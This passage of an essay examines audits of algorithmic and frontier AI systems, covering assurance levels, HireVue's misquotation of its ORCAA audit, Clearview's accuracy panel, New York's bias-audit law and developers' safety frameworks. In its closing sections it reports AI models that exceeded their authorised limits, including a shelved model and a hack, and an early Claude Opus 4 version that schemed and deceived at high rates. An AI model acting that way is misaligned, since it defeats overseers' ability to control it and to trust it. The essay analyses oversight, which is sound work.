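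### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose telling readers how much an audit's evaluators could see. Their January 2026 paper has 48 authors, some of whom work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, while others, including Rishi Bommasani, have studied algorithmic harm from the outside. They define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an assessment of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors must sign an agreement to get that kind of access, so most such audits would count as second-party audits under the stricter usage.

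At the lower of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and look at the whole organisation.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
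- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything material.

The levels make clear how much an auditor relied on the company's word, which older audit reports tended to blur. A plain label of this kind would have helped readers of BABL AI's report on pymetrics or Promontory's on Google. If AAL-4 is out of reach, no frontier evaluation in 2026 can rule out that the developer misled the evaluator, and reports on new models could usefully include this limit.

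Audits at AAL-2 and above would also catch problems that a test of the model alone misses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from examining one component. Two small examples of what this access would reveal are the celebrity lists in *Saving Face* and the way around pymetrics' fairness check that the Northeastern team found in the code.

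To deal with secrecy, the paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that the company will not share directly. But an auditor who reads such a summary must trust whoever built and ran the summariser, and if that is the developer, the auditor is again relying on the company's account.

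Raji and Buolamwini could repeat their facial-recognition test 15 months later without asking anyone, and they found that the products had changed. A commissioned evaluator usually can't return uninvited, so Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit state the assumptions its conclusions depend on and expire automatically when those no longer hold. They want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

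Some of the authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, so they have an interest in the market they describe. But they also ask for rules that would constrain those organisations, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They accept much of what the critics say, writing that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

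### Does deeper access bring deeper dependence?

An evaluator who works inside a company and sees its confidential information may well find it harder to criticise that company than someone with only a customer account. The study of supplier inspections found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they already knew. Sharing confidential information also gives the company a legitimate reason to read the report before publication, and the company could misuse that review to soften it.

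When IBM and Kairos closed or restricted their services, auditors turned to Clarifai. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to one has few alternatives.

However, Bommasani and colleagues had the deepest access to pymetrics' records and published the most damaging results about it. METR's report on the hack used far more of OpenAI's information than an ordinary pre-release test would, and it was harsher on the company than a favourable test result would have been. Both companies chose to open their files, and two cases are too few to establish a rule, but these cases show that deep access does not always produce a mild report.

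An auditor's dependence on a company seems to come mainly from who can end the auditor's access, not from how much the auditor sees. The two are easy to confuse in frontier AI because the same company controls both, but in tax inspection they are separate. Raji and colleagues describe studies in Australia and Malaysia in which auditors examined companies' internal practices and record-keeping as well as the documents they had submitted. By their account, companies audited this way went on to pay more of their taxes and felt less intimidated. The auditors saw more of the company than before, but a tax authority does not need the company's goodwill to come back the following year.

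Hartmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to European law. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms. The AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable right to data or models, so they depend on what companies volunteer, which is sometimes only documentation. Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to add such a right, at least for high-risk systems. They are mostly concerned with discrimination and similar harms, but a developer would have a stronger case for refusing to give many outsiders an unreleased model that might help with an attack. For such models, a legal duty to admit a few vetted evaluators, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo proposed, is more realistic than a general right of access.

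Such a duty would not protect evaluators from influence. Hartmann and colleagues report that scholars worry large platforms could use their market power against the auditors the Digital Services Act requires them to hire. A platform can still pick its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants could before the trial.

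## Who controls what is published, and how it is advertised

Even if an evaluator refuses the developer's money, asks a broad question and reads every file, the public may learn little, because most people hear about the result from the developer. The developer chooses which sentence to quote and may control where the full report appears. HireVue, the hiring-software company that engaged the consultancy ORCAA, did both in January 2021.

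### What ORCAA examined

HireVue's software scored job candidates from recorded video interviews and online games. It had also analysed their facial movements, which the privacy group EPIC complained about to the FTC in 2019. HireVue chose a credible auditor, ORCAA, whose founder, Cathy O'Neil, had written *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a sceptical book about algorithms that make decisions about people.

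ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated 15 December 2020, covers work done that April and May on one product, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career hiring. The software scored each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and dependability. In the case ORCAA studied, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

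ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a researcher on AI fairness and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. It then arranged their concerns in a grid, and HireVue listed steps to address each of the most serious ones.

The conversation revealed that HireVue set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a person to score because they contained too little material, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. ORCAA did not report whether those candidates then got better or worse scores.

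ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and it found no operational risks for clients. It also said that the audit was not comprehensive, that it left out the custom assessments HireVue built to predict results such as sales, and that ORCAA had not checked whether HireVue had made the fixes it listed as done. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, and it warned that the one chosen was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business.

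### What HireVue announced

On 12 January 2021, HireVue issued a press release announcing the audit and the end of visual analysis in new assessments (HireVue, 2021). Its wording differed from ORCAA's in several places.

| Subject | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One use case, "not a comprehensive audit" | Headed as a review of "HireVue's AI Algorithms"; the text names the early-career assessment |
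| How typical the case was | "Not necessarily common or representative" | "A representative use case" |
| Main finding | "The assessments work as advertised" | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" |
| Visual analysis | Out of new models, still being removed from old ones | Removed from all new assessments |
| Fixes | ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances | Not mentioned |

In ORCAA's sentence, "the assessments" meant the ready-made ones for early-career hiring. HireVue replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, so someone who read only the press release could take the finding to cover everything the company sold. In a blog post the same day, *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), inserted the company's name without the brackets.

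The word "representative" is harder to excuse, since ORCAA had written nearly the opposite. Zuloaga later defended it in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates took. That may be true, but HireVue was using ORCAA's authority to support a claim that ORCAA had declined to make.

Zuloaga's post also mentioned plans for more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", which assumes a favorable result before the audits are done. That April HireVue announced that a second commissioned audit, by Landers Workforce Science, had affirmed the scientific basis of its assessments. HireVue quoted a sentence stating that the audit had exposed "no weaknesses that critically undermine" its approach, which leaves open whether the audit found less serious ones.

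### The end of visual analysis

HireVue wrote in the release that it had dropped visual analysis early in 2020, "independently" of the audit, because its own research showed that analysing candidates' words had become much more predictive. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020, the month before ORCAA began its audit. ORCAA's report also lists the change as under way before the audit.

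HireVue's research is plausible. Zuloaga said that nonverbal data usually added about 0.25 per cent to a model's predictive power, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). But the release did not mention the pressure on the company. EPIC (2021) linked the decision to its own complaint. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat (*What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*) that the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal assessment, which had found that the benefit did not justify the concern.

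The company announced the audit at the same time as it announced that it was dropping facial analysis. The audit made the company look willing to be examined, and the timing made the audit look as if it had dealt with the feature people objected to most. ORCAA had recorded stakeholders' worries about visual analysis, such as how it would treat people who cover their heads or faces, but had not tested whether the analysis was fair.

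### The terms for reading the report

Anyone could get ORCAA's audit report on HireVue, but only from HireVue and only after accepting the company's conditions. ORCAA's notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue to download it. The policy researcher Alex Engler downloaded it for a Fast Company article. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler (2021) wrote that he could not quote the report because he had been forced to agree not to share it in any way.

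Under these terms, HireVue could publicly quote the sentence it preferred, while a critic who had read the caveats could only paraphrase them. Zuloaga denied that the terms amounted to a true nondisclosure agreement. She told TechTarget, for *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, that HireVue wanted people to read the report but considered it intellectual property and did not want it "quoted haphazardly". The eight-page report contains no code, data or client names, so it is hard to see what the terms protected apart from the company's own account of it.

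The restriction did not hold. HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) quoted the line saying the audit was not comprehensive and noted that the full report was available on HireVue's website. The press had covered the announcement long before then.

### The objections and the replies

Engler thought HireVue had misrepresented the audit and was more interested in good press than in examining itself. He pointed out that the audit did not cover the predictions of job performance for which HireVue had been criticised, and that older models would keep using facial features for some time. He also wrote that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations, but the audit report contains no such proposal, and both HireVue and ORCAA have said that ORCAA wanted to examine a single case.

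Professional algorithm auditors also objected. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue had turned ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing material and was undermining the whole field. Frida Polli, pymetrics' chief executive, told TechTarget that HireVue had given ORCAA a lot of answers and "nobody confirmed anything". Polli was selling a rival product, but ORCAA's own caveat about the fixes partly supports her claim. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a group that trains AI auditors, told HR Brew that both companies had bought "a consulting gig".

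Parker denied that HireVue had mischaracterised anything. The company also said it had not limited ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis ORCAA asked for. ORCAA's Jacob Appel defended the audit's narrow scope. He told TechTarget that if an audit feels too narrow, the answer may be more audits of other specific uses, because a broader audit would not go as deep.

Neither reply addresses the quotation. Appel came closest when he told VentureBeat that any complaint about how the results were released should be considered alongside the lack of legal requirements. He thought companies should have to disclose audit reports the way listed companies disclose their accounts. O'Neil, the person best placed to say that "representative" was wrong, did not do so publicly. She told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

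ORCAA's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gave up the right to correct its client or chose not to use it. Engler's longer Brookings paper, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, contrasts the case with the Northeastern audit of pymetrics, in which the researchers kept the right to publish. Engler wanted it to be standard for auditors to control their own public reporting, with narrow exceptions for proprietary information that both sides agree on in advance.

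### Clearview AI's panel

An accurately quoted test result can still mislead if the test was weak. Clearview AI sells police forces a facial search engine built from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. In October 2019 it had three people vouch for the engine's accuracy: Jonathan Lippman, a former chief judge of New York State; Nicholas Cassimatis, an AI researcher and entrepreneur; and Aaron Renn, who wrote about cities.

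Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019), in *Accuracy Test Report*, said they had used the same basic methodology as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In 2018 the ACLU had used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. The three-person panel tested the same 535 and the state legislators of California and Texas, 834 people in all. The panelists searched for each person in Clearview's database of 2.8 billion images and looked at the top two results. They found no wrong matches and rated Clearview's product "100% accurate", consistently across all racial and demographic groups.

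The two tests measure different things. The members of Congress were not supposed to be among the arrest photographs, so any match was an error. Clearview searched for politicians in a collection copied from the public internet, which has many photographs of politicians, so there was a correct match to find. The panel learned that the engine can find a well-photographed person who is in the database, but not how often it offers the police an innocent lookalike when the person they want is missing from it.

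The panel fairly noted that the ACLU had used Rekognition's default confidence setting of 80 per cent, when Amazon recommended 95 per cent for police work, and that Clearview's was fixed at 99.6 per cent. A much larger collection also contains more lookalikes who could outrank the right person. These points suggest the ACLU's test was hard on Amazon, but they don't make up for the measurement missing from Clearview's test.

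Clearview included the report in its pitch to the police department of North Miami, and later advertised on its website that an independent panel had rated it 100 per cent accurate "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology". Haskins and Mac, who obtained the report for BuzzFeed News through a public records request, found that no panel member appeared to have expertise in facial recognition. Lippman and Cassimatis said they had not been paid. One of Clearview's founders had known Lippman for years, and the other had met Cassimatis through a mutual friend.

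The ACLU rejected the comparison in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign*, writing that Clearview's test "couldn't be more different" from its own and telling the company to stop "manufacturing endorsements". After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the organisation's name from its website on 28 January 2020, but kept a statement that independent experts had "reviewed and certified" the product. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, still maintained that the test was thorough and that searching a database over 100,000 times larger than the ACLU's had made it harder.

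Clearview's advertising reported its panel's verdict accurately, while HireVue's was not quite accurate about ORCAA's. But Clearview's verdict was itself misleading, as was the use of the ACLU's name. The ACLU could object because it was a large organisation with lawyers, and because its own test was public, so anyone could see how the two differed. A similar claim would be harder to expose if the method supposedly copied were confidential.

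### What a report ought to disclose

A rule against misquoting auditors would have covered HireVue's conduct but not Clearview's, so the proposals accountability researchers made in the following years were mostly about the content of reports. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini based *Who Audits the Auditors?* on their questionnaire and interviews with ten leading figures in the field. They recommended that the law require disclosure of the key components of audit findings for peer review, and that companies tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them. They also wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part in audits, and a formal way to evaluate auditors.

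Peer review would have helped in both cases. A reviewer who knew facial recognition would have asked Clearview's panel about people missing from the database. A reviewer of the ORCAA audit would at least have had the whole text and permission to quote it.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, turned such recommendations into a checklist for AI evaluations. To see how far existing reports met it, they scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, on nine points. A report got 2 for covering a point fully, 1 for touching on it and 0 for leaving it out.

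| What the report tells the reader | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Independent review, contacts and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources the auditors had | 0.35 |
| How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

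The reports score lower on the relationship between the evaluator and the developer than on the model itself. Thirteen of the 20 reports scored 0 for access and resources, and the other seven scored 1. Only three scored above 0 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), all scored 0 on this.

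Staufer and colleagues scored the reports by hand on a coarse scale and judged only what each report disclosed, so a poor evaluation described candidly would score well. The sample ends before METR and Apollo published the funding disclosures now available. Still, the 2025 result is awkward for outside evaluators in particular, because the missing item matters only when an outsider does the evaluation.

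### Who writes up an outside test

The developer writes the system card, so unless the evaluator publishes separately, the public reads about an outside test in the developer's words. Readers could compare accounts for some models, including OpenAI's o1. METR, AISI and OpenAI each published a report on it in late 2024, and Staufer and colleagues scored all three. AISI's report got full marks for its limitations, its scope and the reasons for its choices, while OpenAI's system card got 1 for each. METR's report scored slightly lower than the system card. On average, outside evaluators' reports scored 0.97 and developers' own reports 0.80, so outside authorship seems to help a little, but not reliably.

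Scores varied just as much within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents from 2024 averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44. The company could presumably have matched the highest-scoring document in the other three.

The bigger problem with letting developers control what is reported is that they can withhold unfavorable evaluations. Suppose outsiders evaluate ten models and find something worrying in three, and the developers hold back two of those three reports. The public sees eight reports, seven of them reassuring. Even if all eight are accurate, readers would overestimate how often outside tests go well. A checklist for published reports cannot correct this, because it does not cover the withheld ones. Correcting it requires giving evaluators the right to publish, or at least keeping a public list of the evaluations that took place.

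### The argument of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the two leading developers had accepted the principle of editorial independence for evaluators, at least in words. A column in Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI had called for editorial independence. The columnist, an adviser to large companies, still accused both of wanting independent scrutiny only as long as evaluators did not decide what the public learned. The column cites no contract or suppressed report as evidence, and the charge looks too strong given the positions it describes.

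Under this wording, a company that cannot change a sentence may still be able to declare the facts in it confidential. It can also dispute those facts until the model has been on sale for months. Someone also has to decide which findings count as "key findings".

Frontier evaluators have so far spoken more freely than ORCAA did. METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face hack, and Apollo complained in public about its OpenAI pilot while it was still running, whereas O'Neil could not discuss a finished audit of hiring software. But the public was paying close attention to OpenAI that autumn, so silencing anyone was risky. OpenAI also dismissed three of its researchers in a dispute partly about what they had told outside safety organisations, which showed that a company's view of what is confidential can have serious consequences.

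### Secrets and embarrassments

There are strong reasons to let a developer withhold some information. An evaluator who publishes a way past a model's safeguards gives others instructions for doing the same. The columnist agrees that no evaluator should be able to publish a manual for misuse and call it transparency. Even a bare conclusion can be risky, since an attacker who reads that a named model gives good advice on pathogens knows which model to try. Evaluators also have to keep some of their test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

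These reasons justify withholding much less than companies tend to withhold. Hardly any of the items that *Audit Cards* found missing would help an attacker. It seems difficult to misuse the fact that an evaluator had four days, or that the developer chose it and paid its computing costs. But readers need to know the number of days to judge a reassuring result. Some details might identify individual evaluators, but Staufer and colleagues suggest describing the team as a group instead.

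Details that are dangerous to publish are usually redacted, but redaction can hide embarrassing details just as well, and outside readers can't tell which were removed. Readers of Google's first privacy assessment still cannot tell whether the redacted passages dealt with the Safari episode. It therefore matters who decides what to redact. The column proposes giving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and the existence of any serious disagreement. The committee for disputes between Transluce and OpenAI comes close to this, but its members are not outsiders.

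Companies also want to read a report before it comes out. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits over this demand. The pymetrics contracts show that advance reading can be harmless under strict terms, though her caution is understandable. Much of the protection comes from the fixed deadline, because without one a company could delay publication indefinitely by saying it is still checking for security risks, without ever refusing permission.

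The best argument against a firm right to publish is that companies might stop inviting evaluators. O'Neil said she most often lost work on the advice of companies' lawyers, who told her that if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, it would lose "plausible deniability". Frontier developers may think the same way, and since most of their outside evaluations are voluntary, a strict publishing clause could mean fewer of them. Some evaluators will therefore accept weaker terms to get access. They can still disclose those terms in the report, including whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

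## What follows a bad result: standards, enforcement and voluntary promises

An evaluator with the right to publish can embarrass a company, but the company still decides what to do next. After its civil rights audit of 2018 to 2020, for example, Facebook published the findings in full, including harsh criticism of its leadership, and then chose which findings to act on.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

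Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pressed Facebook for a review, and in May 2018 the company hired Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, to lead one. Megan Cacace, a partner at the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, supported her with a team. Murphy recalls that at first Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and its top management was not actively engaged, but pressure from advocates changed both. She and her colleagues heard from more than 100 organisations, and three Facebook employees supported the review full time.

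Murphy and Cacace (2020), in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, credited the company with real progress. At their urging, it had widened its ban on voter suppression. It had also written a policy against interference with the 2020 census and promised to hire a vice-president for civil rights. But in September 2019 it had confirmed that it exempted politicians from fact-checking, and in May 2020 it left up three posts by President Trump that the auditors told it clearly broke its own rules. They thought that two of the posts helped to suppress votes and that the third spread hateful or violent speech, but Facebook interpreted its rules differently.

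The auditors had a written standard, good access and a definite finding that the company had breached it, but they had no one to appeal to when the company disagreed.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied on 8 July 2020, the day of the final report. In *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020), she promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but wrote that "we won't make every change they call for". The recommendations were not binding, and there was no formal system for holding Facebook to them, as Ortutay reported in *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress* (2020). Rashad Robinson of Color for Change, a group helping to lead an advertising boycott of Facebook, complained of "recommendations that they end up not implementing".

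By the company's own count, Robinson was too pessimistic. In November 2021 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, reported that it had implemented 65 of the audit's 117 recommendations and actions (Meta, 2021). Another 42 were in progress or ongoing, it was still weighing eight, and it had refused two. By March 2023, 97 were implemented or ongoing and Meta had refused six, according to *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023). Roy Austin, the vice-president for civil rights whom Facebook had promised to hire, led a team that Meta had created because of the audit.

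These counts probably overstate the company's progress. Meta assessed its own work, and the 117 items include changes it had already made during the audit. The unfinished items were also among the more important ones. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended* (2021) noted that the company was still only considering a mandatory, company-wide process for finding bias in its AI systems, and mandatory training on bias for the teams that build them. The two recommendations Meta rejected concerned how Facebook handled users' reports of voter interference. Meta said those changes would slow its reviews.

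Two of the firmest changes on the auditors' list of successes came from settlements and did not depend on the audit. The other side can enforce a settlement, unlike a recommendation. In March 2019 Facebook settled a civil rights dispute by agreeing to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit in the United States from targeting people by age, gender or postal code. The auditors found that it had kept this commitment and gone beyond it. Facebook's privacy reviews of new products came from a settlement with the FTC.

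The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), praised Meta for examining itself but warned that "an audit alone does not fix problems of discrimination". In January 2025 Austin announced he was leaving. Axios (2025) reported that in the same week Meta closed a fact-checking operation, loosened its restrictions on hate speech and ended its diversity programmes. The audit had finished four and a half years earlier and did not oblige Meta to keep the changes it had made.

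### New York City's bias audits

In July 2023, after the delays that Guha and colleagues described, New York became the first city in the world to enforce a requirement for bias audits of commercial hiring software. The requirement, set out in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), applies to "automated employment decision tools", roughly software that uses machine learning to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion.

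An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor calculates impact ratios, and the employer must post the report on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

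Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If a tool recommends Black applicants half as often as white ones, the employer has complied once it posts that figure, and may go on using the tool. Federal discrimination law still applies, but the city's law does not link a bad audit result to it. Supporters of the city's law expected that publishing the figures would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and employers to look for fairer software.

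Employers also decide whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool substantially assists only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore get the same scores from the same software, but only one would need an audit because the other says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. An applicant has no way to check this, and the law provides no procedure for challenging it.

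For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the audits. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, about 5 and 3 per cent. Wright and colleagues say that outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, a situation they call "null compliance". An employer without a posted report may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld an unfavourable report.

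Nearly all the reports that Wright and colleagues found gave impact ratios above 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. New York employers may use fair software, or those with bad figures may have withheld them. The law gave employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish, because a published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the city's fines, which the researchers put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

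The study covered only the first months of the law, and interviews from the same period suggest that slow adoption was not the only problem. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, in the second half of 2023 and concluded that the law had "failed to create an effective auditing regime". Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools covered until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data, partly because the duty falls on the employer while the vendor usually holds the model and its records. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules had left much of this open, including how an auditor should gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

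Some of the researchers behind *Auditing Work* had sent the city comments on its draft rules, so they were not neutral. Some auditors with published reports also declined to be interviewed. But the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. In December 2025 the Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The criticisms included mishandled complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

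The Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), explains that the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble spotting breaches when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who did not know that software had scored them would not know to complain. AI Audits USA, a website of statistics on the law, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. The site is a secondary source, but its figures fit the Comptroller's conclusion.

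The department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI expects stricter enforcement and advises employers to prepare for it, but it carries out these audits and would gain from that enforcement. Under *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

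The law did produce some new information. BABL AI's audit of pymetrics is public because of it, and outsiders could criticise the audit's pooled ratios only because they could see them. Adding a pass mark alone might make matters worse, because an employer facing a ban for a ratio of 0.79 would have even more reason to pool its data or to decide that its recruiters don't rely on the score. The city would first have to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers them, for example by requiring every buyer of such software to register it.

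### A standard that is hard to fail

A written standard for auditors might not have solved New York's problem. American forensic laboratories have one, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines how much it guarantees.

When a crime scene yields a mixture of several people's DNA, many laboratories use software to estimate how strongly the mixture points to a suspect. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture with how probable it is if he didn't. Laboratories must test the software before using it on real cases, and since 2020 a standard called ASB 018 has described what those tests should include. Its stated aim is to establish which kinds of sample the software has proved reliable on, so that laboratories do not use it on others.

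Courts can act on such limits. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. But a judge may also take compliance with the relevant standards as reassurance, as in *United States v. Anderson*, where the court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

The researchers studied five test reports on a program called STRmix from four laboratories, written between 2016 and 2024. When they read each requirement of the standard as permissively as its wording allowed, all five reports could pass. Yet none of the laboratories had used the errors it observed to rule out any type of sample.

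| Aim of the standard | Wording of the requirement | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the kinds of sample that real cases involve | Cover "the range of actual casework samples intended for analysis" | None stated what its range was |
| Judge results against expectations set beforehand | "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Described results as "high" or "as expected" |
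| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient studies" | One tested precision on a single four-person mixture, another on eight mixtures |
| Limit use where the software fails | Determine "limitations", a word the standard leaves undefined | None set limits by type of sample |

The Maryland State Police laboratory reported that the software missed true contributors in up to 16 per cent of tests and concluded that it had performed "as expected". A 2016 New York report said that false matches were "not a failure of STRmix". No result could have counted as a failure, because nobody had written down in advance what a failure would be.

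The tests also left out the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a mixture. The software needs this number, and a wrong one can spoil the result. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the true number, which an analyst would not know in a real case. New York's report argued that a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested this.

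The study shows what the standard permits, though a strict assessor might still have failed some of these reports. Only Maryland claims in its report to comply with ASB 018. Three of the five reports predate the standard, so it cannot have caused their faults. The researchers think it did not lead the three laboratories to revise those reports either, since none had added an updated report to the public collection they searched.

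The standard is loosely worded because laboratories vary in size and in the cases they receive, and a fixed list of tests would suit few of them. It could have kept that flexibility by requiring each laboratory to set its own limits before testing and to stop using the software beyond them. Laboratories would still choose the limits, but they could then fail to meet them.

### What two developers did with their own rules

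A frontier developer's safety framework roughly follows that approach, because it sets limits before the tests. Its weakness is that the developer can rewrite those limits.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Like "sufficient" in the DNA standard, "significant" is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic makes that judgment. The new condition also depends on rivals' progress, which no evaluator can learn by testing Anthropic's model. An evaluator could now report a result that would once have called for a pause, and Anthropic could continue development without breaking its policy.

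There is a serious case for the change. If one company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and a pledge that a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. Anthropic made the change openly, and its new framework is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may give outsiders more to check. But people wanted the pledge for the moment when the company would lose its position by pausing, and a promise that lapses then gives little protection. Facebook's experience suggests that a company will keep the changes that require the least sacrifice.

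OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is evidence against the view that developers test only for show. It shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Nothing public suggests that a regulator ordered the delay, and holding back a finished product is expensive.

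Part of the explanation is probably the Hugging Face hack two months earlier, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to avoid another model that exceeded its instructions. But the case also resembles that of Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which failed an internal examination too.

Internal testing gives the public little information, however. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's decision from press reports, and they don't know how bad the results were or what result would allow a release. If OpenAI decides in a few months that the model has improved enough, nobody else will be able to check whether the test results support that decision.

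### Whether an outside evaluation has stopped a release

There seems to be no public case in which a commissioned outside evaluation stopped a release altogether. The nearest is from May 2025, when Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had found that an early version schemed and deceived at high rates. Apollo advised against deploying that version, publicly or inside the company. Anthropic released the finished model after concluding that further work had largely removed this behavior.

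That is a respectable outcome. Apollo gave blunt advice, Anthropic published it, and the version Apollo had warned about did not go on sale. But Anthropic itself decided that the fault was fixed, and it had no obligation to wait for Apollo to agree. Apollo was in much the same position as Murphy at Facebook, although Anthropic was more inclined to listen.

It is hard to interpret the lack of known cases in which an evaluation stopped a release. Evaluators may not have found anything bad enough. Developers usually show them a model late, after it has passed internal tests, so they may never see the worst versions. Their findings can also lead to an extra safeguard or a restricted launch, which is a real consequence even though the model is still released. And a developer that cancelled a model on an evaluator's advice might not disclose it.

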